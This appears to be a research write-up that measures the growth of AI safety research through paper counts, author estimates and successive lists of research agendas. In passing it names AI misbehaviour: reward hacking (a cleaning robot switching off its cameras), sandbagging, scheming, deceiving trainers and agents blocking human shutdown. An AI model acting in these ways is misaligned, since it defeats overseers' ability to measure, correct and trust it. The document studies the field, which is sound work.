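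Silva and Oduro also ran samples through Google's Gemma 4, a model from a different family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on which papers to keep as candidates for safety or ethics, and 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was one of a paper's main aims. Cohen's kappa for the second step was only 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A human reader checked 34 of the disagreements at that step and sided with the original model in 29. The step removed 990 of the 3,172 safety candidates, so a laxer rule could have raised Silva and Oduro's total by up to 45%.

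The hundredfold rise in the first count starts from only nine papers in 2019. If the model missed nine others that year, the rise was about 55-fold. Safety's share of accepted papers rose 25-fold, and the remaining factor of 4.4 comes from the conferences accepting more papers overall. The 2026 figures don't include NeurIPS, which hadn't taken place yet.

Four topics account for 73% of the 2,328 papers: interpretability (657), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), and red-teaming (286). Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail. Only 9 papers are about control, meaning ways to limit the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned. Dangerous-capability evaluations are the subject of 55 papers, or 2%, although evaluations groups employ a sixth of the staff in McAleese's 2025 table. These groups publish much of their work in reports and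 preprints, which a count of conference papers leaves out.

The topic counts are also less reliable than the totals. Silva and Oduro count 127 papers on adversarial robustness and 422 on red-teaming, while the forum group counts 298 and 286. They cover different years and conferences, but the two topics also overlap so much that a model could easily put the same paper in either.

### Why papers grew faster than staff

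From 2022 to 2025, the number of safety papers at the three conferences grew 15.5-fold, while the number of technical staff in McAleese's tables grew 2.2-fold. Papers per counted staff member therefore increased about sevenfold.

Larger conferences explain some of this. If safety had kept its 1% share, there would have been about 118 safety papers in 2025, 2.5 times as many as in 2022. Staff grew by a similar amount, so the rise in safety's share is most of what remains to be explained.

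One possible reason is that each researcher now writes more papers, perhaps with help from AI. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, tested this for computer science as a whole with the identity

P = A × Q

Between 2022 and 2025, growth in the number of authors accounted for 98.9% of the growth in papers on arXiv, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from growth in average output per author, with each paper divided equally among its authors. Counting only first authors lowers the 98.9% to 91.1%.

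People who published in both 2021 and 2025 became 41% more productive on average. But newcomers were on average only a third as productive as these continuing authors, which kept the overall average almost flat. If established safety researchers improved by the same 41%, this would explain a factor of 1.4 out of the sevenfold increase. Rising productivity could be the main reason for the increase only if safety differed enormously from the rest of computer science.

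The average number of authors per arXiv paper also rose, from 2.6 in 2010–2012 to 4.8 in 2023–2025. A researcher's publication list can therefore get longer without the field producing more papers per person.

#### A wider meaning of "safety"

The forum group applied the same definition to every year, so the rise doesn't come from a looser definition. But the count can still rise when researchers change topics. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, research on fooling an image classifier counts as reliability, while research on fooling a large language model counts as safety. A university lab that switched from image classifiers to language models between 2019 and 2025 would enter the safety count with the same people and much the same methods.

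*Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a broader definition and counts about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, safety research tries to make AI systems do their intended jobs "with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions, and includes work on robustness, explainability and bias. Staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then trained a classifier using keyword rules and other rough signals, each of which was at least 74% precise on that sample.

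ETO found that yearly output grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, or about 33% a year. That is close to McAleese's headcount growth and far below the 83% a year in the conference count from 2019 to 2023. Safety made up about 2% of AI research, the same share as in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022. By this definition, safety research grew only about as fast as AI research as a whole. Some of the growth in the narrower conference count therefore probably comes from a shift in topics within a larger body of safety research, although ETO's figures stop just before the steepest part of the rise.

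The strictest definition, used in Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, covers work motivated by the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. In a comment on the database's forum post, one of the compilers called papers by Dan Hendrycks "very borderline" because they would probably exist even if nobody were worried about transformative AI. Hendrycks went on to run the Center for AI Safety, which McAleese counts as a safety organisation. A classifier that reads only abstracts can't judge motive well, because authors often leave out why they chose a problem.

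Two other counts fall between these extremes. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) searched twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and used a language model to check the results. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 known papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and kept those that Anthropic's model Claude confidently classed as safety papers.

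| Count | Years | Safety papers | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | Ten conferences |
| Forum group | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | Three conferences |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 mixed with ethics | Twelve conferences |
| *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | 2020–2026 | Almost 4,000 | Citations of known safety papers |
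| ETO | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | English-language AI research |

#### Academics missing from staff lists

The best evidence on academics comes from the forum group's second pass, in which it searched the full text of the safety papers for links to safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or 16%. The group estimated that it missed about a tenth of affiliations, and correcting for this would raise the 2026 share to about 17%.

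The number of papers with a link grew 30-fold, while the number without one grew 200-fold. The 16% overstates the share written by staff at safety organisations, because it includes university papers whose only link is an acknowledgement of a safety funder. Most of the growth in conference papers therefore comes from people who would not appear in a table like McAleese's. They don't account for all of it, because papers with a link grew by 63% a year, about twice as fast as the headcount, though from a base of only five papers.

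ETO's *AI safety* page, which uses a broader definition, shows a similar pattern. The universities and institutes with the most articles from 2019 to 2024 were Carnegie Mellon (646), Tsinghua (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494). McAleese's 2025 technical table has no row for either Chinese institution. The number of articles with a Chinese author grew by 365% over the period, compared with 66% for those with an American author.

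Many of these people are probably experienced researchers who changed fields. Li and colleagues found that about three quarters of people posting their first computer-science paper on arXiv had already published elsewhere. If safety attracts people in the same way, the number of safety authors can grow much faster than organisations can hire and train staff.

#### Moving from forums to conferences

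Researchers who used to write forum posts may also have started submitting to conferences. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of respondents called the Alignment Forum their main outlet. If all of them had switched to conferences and written as many papers as everyone else, the number of conference papers would have doubled.

Even a doubling would be well short of sevenfold. Most regular forum authors also work at safety organisations or get money from safety funders, so most of their papers should be among the 16% with such a link. The move from forums to conferences therefore probably accounts for only a small part of the growth since 2022.

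### The 2022 analysis of papers and posts

Earlier counts of output drew more on forum posts. *Researching Alignment Research* (Jan Kirchner and colleagues, 2022) analyzed a collection of alignment articles from the Alignment Forum and arXiv. The number of articles rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, or by at least 82% a year. The analysis came out in June 2022, so the 2022 figure can't be a full-year count.

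McAleese noted that forum posts had grown much faster than arXiv papers. The forum opened in 2018, according to McAleese's table, so part of the rise comes from researchers gaining a new outlet where posting takes much less work than writing a paper.

Gaps in the data affected the arXiv counts. In *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, the forum version of the analysis, the team reported a surprising fall in arXiv papers in recent years, then found that the fall was spurious and corrected the dataset. The arXiv collection built on Riedel and Deibel's 2020 database, which had none of the later papers.

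#### Five clusters

Kirchner's team also had a computer sort the articles into groups. The method, k-means clustering, represents each article as a point, so that articles with similar text are close together. It picks k centres, assigns every article to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It tries to make this sum as small as possible:

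W = Σ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the position of article i and cᵢ is the centre of its cluster. The lowest possible W never rises as k increases, and it reaches zero when every article has its own cluster. The team therefore had to choose k itself, and it acknowledged that its choice of five was subjective.

The five clusters were agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reused them to categorize the field's research. Its tool alignment cluster alone covers interpretability, scalable oversight (supervising systems that are hard for people to check) and the alignment of large language models. It also cites the same work on adversarial training under both tool alignment and agent alignment, so even with only five clusters, there is some overlap.

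Hand-made lists from the same year divide the field much more finely. The last four rows of the table in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* cover Sam Bowman's datasets for testing language models, a two-person theoretical project called Selection Theorems, a team studying how training gives a system its values, and Truthful AI's work on deception. The computer found only slightly more clusters than that in the whole literature. The two counts can't be used to check each other, because the clusters group articles by subject and the list groups people by goal.

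Clusters also depend on which articles are included. ETO identified safety clusters in a general map of scientific research, including clusters on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, by CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, put its "AI Risks and Futures" cluster in an appendix as a bonus. The concerns McAleese uses to define the field were peripheral in that analysis.

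### How many papers make someone a researcher

A count of authors needs a minimum number of papers, and the choice of minimum changes the total enormously. By the version of Lotka's law that McAleese fitted to six months of Alignment Forum posts in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, about 80/x^2.3 authors had x posts. This gives 80 people with one post, 16 with two and 6 with three. Adding up every possible number of posts gives

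80 × (1 + 1/2^2.3 + 1/3^2.3 + …) ≈ 80 × 1.43 ≈ 115 authors

| Minimum number of posts in six months | Authors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 115 |
| 2 | 35 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 3 |

Requiring a second post removes 70% of the authors. Some of those removed work on safety full-time but write slowly, and some of those who remain may post often about spare-time work. The share removed also depends on the length of the period, because many people with one post would write another over two years.

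The drop is even sharper in conference data. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors who had written only safety papers, and 1,233 of them (13%) had written at least two. McAleese's formula predicts 30%. Part of the difference arises because Roytburg and Miller put anyone who also wrote about ethics in a separate mixed group, and people with more papers were more likely to have written about both. Across the two fields combined, 22% of the 20,690 authors had at least two papers.

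The first number, 9,634, is 16 times McAleese's 2025 headcount, and the second, 1,233, is about twice that headcount. Neither is an estimate of full-time staff. The 9,634 include students and collaborators who helped once, and somebody with two safety papers in six years may have spent most of that time on other work. The 1,233 also include people who have since left the field and omit staff who never publish at conferences.

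### Google Scholar profiles

Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, lets researchers list their interests on a profile. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese reports about 45 profiles with the label "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, and treats this increase as evidence that the non-technical field has grown.

The increase of at least 88% a year is weak evidence about the number of people doing the work. People can add the label without having published on the subject. A law professor who has long studied technology regulation may add it because the term has become popular, and someone who moves to another subject has little reason to remove it. "AI governance" also covers work unrelated to existential risk, such as a company's procedures for checking its hiring software.

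The label didn't help much in finding new people in 2022 either. Of the 45 people, McAleese found only about 8 who weren't at organisations already in the table, and used them to estimate the "Other" row for non-technical work. It would be more useful to check what a random sample of the people in the 300 profiles had published in the past year.

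## Lists of research agendas, 2015 to 2022

Research agendas are harder to count than researchers or papers because they have no natural unit. Before the yearly reviews began in 2023, people who listed agendas used different units. Between December 2014 and August 2022, researchers and donors published at least nine lists of what the field was doing or ought to do. An item could be a maths problem, a complete plan for building safe AI, or a company.

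### Lists of open problems

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out MIRI's technical agenda. It starts from three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues its goals, specifying good goals, and making sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. These lead to six research topics, which contain 15 labeled problems, 14 technical and one philosophical. The document therefore has 3, 6 or 15 items, depending on whether one counts challenges, topics or problems.

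One of the 15 is ontology identification. Suppose programmers give an agent the goal of making diamond, which they define as a particular arrangement of atoms. If the agent later models the world in terms of quantum physics instead of atoms, it needs a way to identify diamond in the new model.

Soares and Fallenstein chose topics that were tractable, uncrowded, specific to alignment and too risky to leave to future AI systems. They left out program verification, which they thought crucial, because plenty of people already worked on it. Because the list deliberately favours neglected topics, it is a poor guide to what researchers were doing in 2014. Two years later, MIRI had only 7 research fellows, or about one for every two problems. By then it also had a second agenda. The first got its present title in 2016 to distinguish the two, according to a note added to MIRI's *Our new technical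 research agenda overview* (2014).

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, covered much more ground. The article first appeared in 2015 and went with an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. It has four headings on economics, such as forecasting which jobs machines will take over, and five on law and ethics, such as liability for self-driving cars. Four more cover computer science:

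- verification, or proving that a system meets its formal requirements
- validity, or making sure that those requirements are the right ones
- security against outside manipulation
- control by humans once the system is running

The article then repeats the same four headings for the long term, which brings the total to 17, 13 of them distinct. Nine of the 13 cover economics, law or ethics, which most later lists leave out.

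All six of MIRI's topics appear in the long-term part of this article, four under validity, one under verification and one under control. Adding them to the 13 headings would therefore count the same work twice. The two lists also share some sources. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Tegmark runs, published a longer survey of research questions, with thanks to Soares and MIRI for their agenda.

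Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted problems that machine-learning researchers could start experimenting on straight away. They named five and illustrated them with an office-cleaning robot:

- Avoiding side effects: the robot shouldn't knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Avoiding reward hacking: it shouldn't switch off its cameras so that it sees no mess.
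- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones without asking about every object.
- Safe exploration: it shouldn't find out what happens when a wet mop touches a socket.
- Distributional shift: it shouldn't assume that what worked in an office is safe in a factory.

Each of these five problems is much broader than one of MIRI's 15. For side effects alone, Amodei and colleagues discuss five approaches, from penalising any change to the environment to making the robot unsure of its own reward. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), the five problems came from a survey of 170 papers. The list is short because Amodei and colleagues divided the subject coarsely, so its length doesn't show that the field had shrunk since 2014.

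At the other extreme is Richard Mallah's map of the field, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Research Landscape*, which combines several agendas with other papers in one large diagram. Its text version, *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), has separate entries for decision theory and logical counterfactuals. MIRI's agenda treats logical counterfactuals as a problem within decision theory, so a count of the map's entries would mix topics with parts of topics. The institute's second map, the *Value Alignment Research Landscape*, also covers ethics and governance, so any difference in length between the two maps would mostly reflect their difference in scope.

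### Organisations, proposals and research areas

Larks, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, reviewed the field's research every year to help donors decide where to give, and arranged the reviews by organisation because people donate to organisations. The *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* covers research from 2017. It has sections on six organisations, including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and a few general sections for everyone else. DeepMind and OpenAI already employed safety researchers but don't have their own sections, probably because they didn't need readers' donations.

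Each proposal in Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) is a complete plan for building safe advanced AI, which makes it the largest unit used in any of these lists. Each plan needs to explain why its training objective is a good one (outer alignment) and how training will produce a model that actually pursues that objective (inner alignment). Hubinger also asks whether each plan could compete with other ways of building AI.

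The number of such plans can grow without any new techniques. In a hypothetical example, pairing three ways of choosing a good objective with four ways of checking the trained model gives 12 possible proposals from seven techniques. A fifth way of checking would add three more proposals.

Andrew Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) assesses how much existing areas of AI research could help with existential safety. Critch also wrote a longer report with David Krueger, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which compares its own research directions with the earlier agendas. It notes that many of its directions could count as approaches to the broader priorities of Russell and colleagues, so one item on the 2015 list can contain several from 2020. It also notes that MIRI's agenda doesn't deal with AI systems that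 serve several groups of people with different interests. Neel Nanda's *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (2021) is arranged by type of approach.

### The 2022 overview

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland spent about 75 hours on *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an attempt to explain who was doing what across the whole field, which no earlier list had done. Its main table has columns for each approach's name, the problem it focuses on, a summary of the current work, and its scale.

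Only 5 of the 24 entries in the first column, headed "Approach", are lines of work, such as Steven Byrnes's research on AI that learns the way human brains do. The others are 15 organisations and 4 professors' university labs.

| Reported size | Rows | People |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Conjecture | About 130 |
| About 7 to 15 | Redwood, MIRI, Ought, Truthful AI, Jacob Steinhardt's lab, Fund for Alignment Research, Center for AI Safety, Center on Long-Term Risk, David Krueger's lab | About 85 |
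| 6 or fewer | Team Shard, brain-like AGI safety, Aligned AI, Alignment Research Center, Encultured, Future of Humanity Institute's causal group, Selection Theorems, externalized reasoning oversight | About 25 |
| No figure | Dylan Hadfield-Menell's lab, Sam Bowman's lab | – |

The rows total about 240 people, using the midpoint where Larsen and Lifland give a range. A third of the rows together account for only a tenth of the people. The smallest, externalized reasoning oversight, was one person's summer project on getting a language model to reason in plain English that others can check. OpenAI, with 30 alignment researchers, also has a single row.

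A month later, McAleese counted 197 people in named groups, compared with Larsen and Lifland's total of 240. Two companies account for most of the difference. Larsen and Lifland guessed that Anthropic had 35 technical staff, while McAleese estimated 15 safety researchers there. They put OpenAI at 30, compared with McAleese's 20. Their total is also rough because their table mixes researchers, employees, students and full-time equivalents.

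#### Rows without agendas, and agendas without rows

The number of rows would be a fair count of agendas if each group had exactly one. Larsen and Lifland's own descriptions show that many don't. Five of the organisations have sections with several headings:

| Organisation | Headings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | Agent foundations, deception and inner alignment |
| Conjecture | 4 | Interpretability, using language models to speed up alignment research |
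| Anthropic | 3 | Interpretability, scaling laws |
| Alignment Research Center | 2 | Finding out what a model knows, testing whether it could seek power |
| Redwood | 2 | Adversarial training, interpretability |

Replacing these 5 rows with their 16 headings raises the total from 24 to 35, which is still too low for some organizations. Larsen and Lifland write that no single agenda describes DeepMind's alignment team well, and a former intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI commented that Stuart Russell's students had their own agendas, which only sometimes overlapped with his.

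The table has a row for the Fund for Alignment Research, although Adam Gleave, one of its board members, told readers that it "doesn't have a research agenda per se". The fund provides engineers and other support for other people's projects.

A new organisation therefore adds a row to the list whether or not it brings a new idea. Nine of the 24 rows are dated as starting in 2021 or 2022, so a table made the same way at the end of 2020 would have had at most about 15. Some of the new groups did bring new ideas, such as Encultured, which was making an online video game to test whether an AI could join in without ruining it for everyone else. But Anthropic and Conjecture have separate rows even though both were working on interpretability.

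A list can also grow because a group splits. Beth Barnes's tests for power-seeking had a heading under the Alignment Research Center in 2022. The team later became a separate organisation, METR, which has its own row in McAleese's 2025 table. If Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical work at MIRI had moved to a new institute, Larsen and Lifland's table would have grown to 25 rows without any change in the research.

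#### Who asked to be included

As many as six rows of the present table in *What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a quarter of the total, are there because readers of the draft pointed out omissions in the comments. Krueger called the lack of academic groups "a pretty glaring oversight" and named four professors besides himself who had some connection to the community. He and three of the four are now in the table. Gleave pointed out that the Fund for Alignment Research was missing, and two people asked for the causal group at the Future of Humanity Institute.

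Krueger also named three professors with weaker ties to the community, at MIT, Stanford and the University of Massachusetts, none of whom appeared in the table. Lifland replied that the omission of academic groups was not malicious, and admitted knowing little about what most of them were doing or why. Another commenter had spent about two hours reading academic papers and websites, and found it fairly quick to summarise the work but hard to tell whether the researchers had existential risk in mind. A further comment called for the community to judge work by its technical content rather than the researchers' motives, which would have made the table much longer even though the amount of research was the same.

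### Interpretability from list to list

The number of entries an idea has in the lists has little to do with the amount of work on it. Interpretability, for example, has no item in MIRI's agenda. The closest item is ontology identification, which also involves finding a human concept inside a machine's model of the world. Russell and colleagues don't give interpretability a heading either, though under validity they ask how a system's learned versions of human concepts would carry over to unfamiliar situations.

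Amodei and colleagues mention interpretability, which they call "transparency", only in a list of related subjects outside their five problems. Chris Olah, one of the coauthors, was leading Anthropic's interpretability work by 2022. Interpretability has a much bigger part in Hubinger's 11 proposals, all of which, according to Larsen and Lifland, rely on it to stop a model from deceiving its trainers. Counting the proposals that use interpretability would therefore give 11, although they all use the same technique.

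The 2022 table includes interpretability in the current approach of three organisations, Anthropic, Conjecture and Redwood, but doesn't give it a row of its own. The following year, Gavin Leech's index split it into six entries, two of them named after the organisations doing the work. Across the successive lists, interpretability goes from no entries to one passing mention, then 11 plans, three organisations and six entries. Interpretability research grew a great deal over these years, but these numbers don't measure by how much.

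The prominence of other ideas varied between lists. MIRI's agenda includes "domesticity", the problem of giving an agent a reason to have little impact on the world. Russell and colleagues mention it in passing under "control", while Amodei and colleagues make it one of their five main problems and call it avoiding side effects. Corrigibility is a separate topic in MIRI's agenda, but Amodei and colleagues give it only a brief remark, in their discussion of side effects, about agents that might block a human from shutting them down. The 2022 table includes corrigibility as one of several problems in MIRI's row and omits side effects.

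### Why the numbers don't make a series

The lists also grow for different reasons, as the last column here shows.

| List | Year | Items | What would add an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein | 2014 | 15 problems in 6 topics | Someone states another open problem |
| Russell and colleagues | 2015 | 17 headings, 13 of them different | Someone includes another subject |
| Amodei and colleagues | 2016 | 5 problems | Someone finds another way for training to go wrong |
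| Mallah's map | 2017 | Topics and subtopics | Someone splits a topic |
| Larks | 2017 | 6 organisations | A group opens that donors might support |
| Hubinger | 2020 | 11 proposals | Someone combines techniques in a new way |
| Critch | 2020 | Research areas | Another area of AI starts to look relevant |
| Nanda | 2021 | Types of approach | Someone tries a new type |
| Larsen and Lifland | 2022 | 24 groups and lines of work | Someone founds a group |

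The calculated growth rate of research agendas depends on the starting list. Growth to the 24 rows of 2022 works out to 30% a year from the 5 problems of 2016, 6% from MIRI's 15 problems in 2014, and 19% from MIRI's 6 topics that same year. McAleese's two headcounts also give 30% a year for researchers, but the match with the first figure is a coincidence and doesn't show that agendas kept pace with researchers.

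The figures for 2022 vary by a factor of seven. Counting the overview's rows gives 24 and counting its headings gives 35, while *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) used computer analysis to sort the literature into five clusters.

The two lists of organisations come closest to using the same unit, but they don't match either. The 2022 table, which covers only technical work, includes three of Larks's six organisations but not the Global Catastrophic Risks Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk or AI Impacts. Going from 3 technical organisations to 15 in five years would be 38% growth a year, but Larks's sections leave out at least DeepMind and OpenAI. Including those two lowers the rate to 25%, which mostly measures growth in the number of organisations.

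### How varied the work was in 2015 and in 2022

The early lists mainly proposed work, while the 2022 overview describes what people were already working on. In 2014 almost everyone in the field worked at MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute, and in 2015 the field probably had no more than 30 people. So few people can't have been making serious progress on all 15 of MIRI's problems and everything Russell and colleagues suggested, so the early lists make the field look more varied than it was. The 2022 table understates the variety because it combines several agendas in single rows and leaves out most academics. The real increase in variety was therefore probably bigger than the increase from 15 items to 24 suggests.

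Much of the new variety came from work on language models. By 2022 researchers were testing whether these models could seek power, training them on human feedback, checking their written reasoning and trying to use them for alignment research. None of these is an item on the lists from 2014 to 2016. The methods were also more varied than in MIRI's agenda, which was entirely formal theory. An appendix to the 2022 overview classifies 6 of 12 groups as mostly applied, 3 as mostly conceptual and 3 as a mixture.

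Two of the five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, side effects and safe exploration, seem to have dropped out by 2022, when neither is named as the focus of any row in the table. Scalable oversight is a focus of three rows, and distributional shift and a form of reward hacking each appear in at least one. Researchers may still have worked on the two missing problems, since safe exploration already had a sizable academic literature in 2016 and academics are the people the 2022 table is most likely to miss.

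The increase in variety was also uneven. Gleave saw a few agendas with many people, mostly human-feedback training and interpretability, and a long tail of very different ideas with one to three people each. A newcomer in 2022 could choose from far more kinds of work than one in 2015, but most of the jobs were in a few of them.

Counting agendas also misses turnover. If a field replaced all 15 of its agendas with 15 new ones, its count would not change. Gavin Leech wrote in 2023 that the live agendas had "changed completely" in five years. He exaggerated, because MIRI was still working on decision theory and on agents that are part of the world they reason about, both of which were in its 2014 agenda.

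## The yearly agenda reviews of 2023, 2024 and 2025

Three reviews led by Gavin Leech come closest to a series. All three use the research agenda as their unit, and each of the later two started from the previous year's list. A typical entry has a short description, an explanation of how the work is supposed to help, some names, a rough number of FTEs and the year's papers and posts. But the reviewers changed how they searched and divided up the field, so the totals need some adjustment before they can show a trend.

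### How the reviewers made each list

Gavin Leech wrote the 2023 index without funding. It included an agenda if Leech had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. Leech first planned to cover only alignment in a strict sense. People pointed out that this would exclude most of the work, including evaluations and the less ambitious kinds of interpretability, so the index became a list of technical safety work.

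For the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, the team collected every post on the Alignment Forum and read the top 100 by votes and novelty. They also searched conferences and arXiv for work that isn't posted on the forums. Their rule for inclusion was "vibes: whether it seems relevant to us".

The 2025 search was much bigger. According to the *Methodology* page, the team gathered about 3,300 candidate links and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones and sort the rest. This left systematic gaps, so the team went through the filtered links by hand. Ten friends who work in AI safety reviewed a draft of about 80 pages, and the team asked another 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

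| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per entry | Not given | About one hour | About two hours |
| Main sections | Understanding models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the problem, theory, labs | The same first four, safety by design, miscellaneous | Labs, black-box safety, white-box safety, safety by construction, getting AI to solve the problem, theory, multi-agent work, evaluations |
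| Links | About 200 | About 300 | About 800 |

(Black-box work looks at what a model does, and white-box work looks at what happens inside it.)

The team explains the jump to 800 links by saying "We looked harder and the field has grown." Their figures suggest that looking harder could account for most of it. The 2024 review describes 61 agendas and organisations, which at an hour each is 61 hours of work. The 2025 review describes 79, which at two hours each is 158 hours. Both teams therefore found about five links per hour. This makes the number of links poor evidence of how much the field grew, though the comparison doesn't rule out growth, because the hours are rough and the 2025 team had software to help.

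### Counting the entries

Counted by the same rule, the three lists have 49 entries in 2023, 46 in 2024 and 74 in 2025. An entry is a line of work with its own short description, at the lowest level of headings. The counts exclude the sections on companies and other organisations with mixed programmes, the appendices, and the lists of inactive work.

The *Methodology* page gives about 70 agendas for 2025. The small difference may come from iterative alignment, which was a single entry in 2023 and 2024. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* has six entries under its general description of iterative alignment, including ones for changing the model during pre-training, changing it afterwards, and giving it instructions while it runs. None of the six has its own staff estimate. Counting them as one entry brings the total to 69.

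Classification also explains part of the fall from 49 to 46. The section for organisations that didn't follow one agenda grew from 6 descriptions in 2023 to 15 in 2024. The 2024 team admitted that much of the most interesting work was in this miscellaneous section, and thought that either their categories or the idea of arranging the field as a tree might be wrong.

| Way of counting | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
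|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries outside the organisation sections | 49 | 46 | 74 | +61% |
| With evaluations merged into one entry | 46 | 44 | 63 | +43% |
| With evaluations and iterative alignment each merged | 46 | 44 | 58 | +32% |
| Without entries named after organisations, and with evaluations merged | 31 | 28 | 63 | +125% |
| With the organisation sections added | 55 | 61 | 79 | +30% |

In every version, the figure rises or falls modestly, if at all, from 2023 to 2024, then rises by between 30% and 125% in 2025.

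#### Splitting evaluations

Evaluations had three entries in the 2024 review: tests of capability and safety, red-teaming, and a search for strange behaviour in models. In the 2025 review they had twelve. The search for strange behaviour had moved elsewhere and become "model psychopathology", so the like-for-like increase was from two entries to twelve.

Some of the twelve overlap by definition. The description of deception evaluations includes sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. Sandbagging also has its own entry, as does scheming, which the team describes as a sophisticated form of deception. Merging these three entries would reduce the total from 74 to 72 without leaving out any research.

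However, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) lists 183 papers across the twelve entries, from 3 on self-replication to 57 on red-teaming. That is an average of about 15 papers per entry, compared with between 9 and 10 in the rest of the review, so evaluations are divided less finely than other subjects even after the split. The merged count of 63 is better for comparison with 2024, while the full count of 74 treats the subjects within 2025 more evenly.

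Interpretability grew from 10 entries in 2024 to 14 in 2025, counting the same topics in both years. The 2024 interpretability section had only 7 entries, but the white-box section of 2025 also covers activation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity to steer its output, and work on how structure forms during training. Those topics had 3 entries elsewhere in the 2024 review. Evaluations, iterative alignment and interpretability together account for 18 of the 28 entries added in 2025.

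#### Removing organisation names

The 2023 and 2024 reviews each have sixteen entries with an organisation's name in the heading, such as "Redwood: control evaluations" or "Conjecture: Cognitive Software". The 2025 review has none. The team said the new agendas were "less charisma-based and more about solution type".

Removing named organisations makes this comparison worse, although it is meant to stop a new institution from counting as a new idea. Much of these organisations' work is still in the 2025 list under a different heading. For example, the theory group at the Alignment Research Center had an entry under its own name in 2024. In 2025 the same line of work is called "heuristic explanations", with most of the same researchers. The recount removes this work from the 2024 list but keeps it in the 2025 list.

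Similarly, the entry for Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems, became "AI explanations of AIs". AE Studio, a consultancy with a safety research team, moved from the miscellaneous section to the main list as "The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach". The 125% rise therefore comes largely from renaming. The 32% rise, calculated with evaluations and iterative alignment merged in every year, is probably the fairest of the five for the main list, although it still includes smaller splits.

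### New agendas, mergers and the graveyard

The entries changed more than the totals did. Of the 49 entries in 2023, 36 have a clear successor in the main list of 2024. That list has 46 entries, and the other ten are new that year.

The other 13 disappeared, two of them through mergers. The team combined two 2023 entries for activation engineering, one under interpretability and one under control, which had much the same list of outputs. It also combined two plans for using formal proofs to keep AI systems within safe limits into "guaranteed safe AI". Elicit, a company building AI research assistants, moved to the miscellaneous section. Another eight, including imitation learning and work on predictions that influence what they predict, no longer had an entry in the main list.

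The review put the last two in separate lists for inactive work. One group's study of how language models interact went into the "graveyard", for work known to have stopped, and Anthropic's externalised reasoning oversight went into a list of agendas without public outputs that year.

The second case, the one-person summer project of 2022, shows why it's hard to say when an agenda has ended. After its year without outputs, the idea of checking a model's written reasoning returned in 2025 as chain-of-thought monitoring, with 17 outputs and an estimated 10 to 100 FTEs. The 2024 list also included a related one-person proposal to keep a model's written reasoning honest by separating it from the final answer. Someone counting agendas could record one as ending in 2024 and another as beginning in 2025, although researchers were developing much the same idea throughout.

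The 2023 review also had an entry for "safety scaffolds", meaning layers of detectors and filters around a model. The 2024 review had no such entry, but the idea returned in the 2025 list as "safeguards", with more than 100 FTEs working on classifiers and monitors that block harmful behaviour.

The graveyard covers several kinds of ending. The 2024 graveyard included a closed institute, MIRI's agent foundations programme, the Cambridge version of a university lab that had an entry under Mila, and the name "OpenAI Superalignment Team". Agent foundations has an entry again in the 2025 review.

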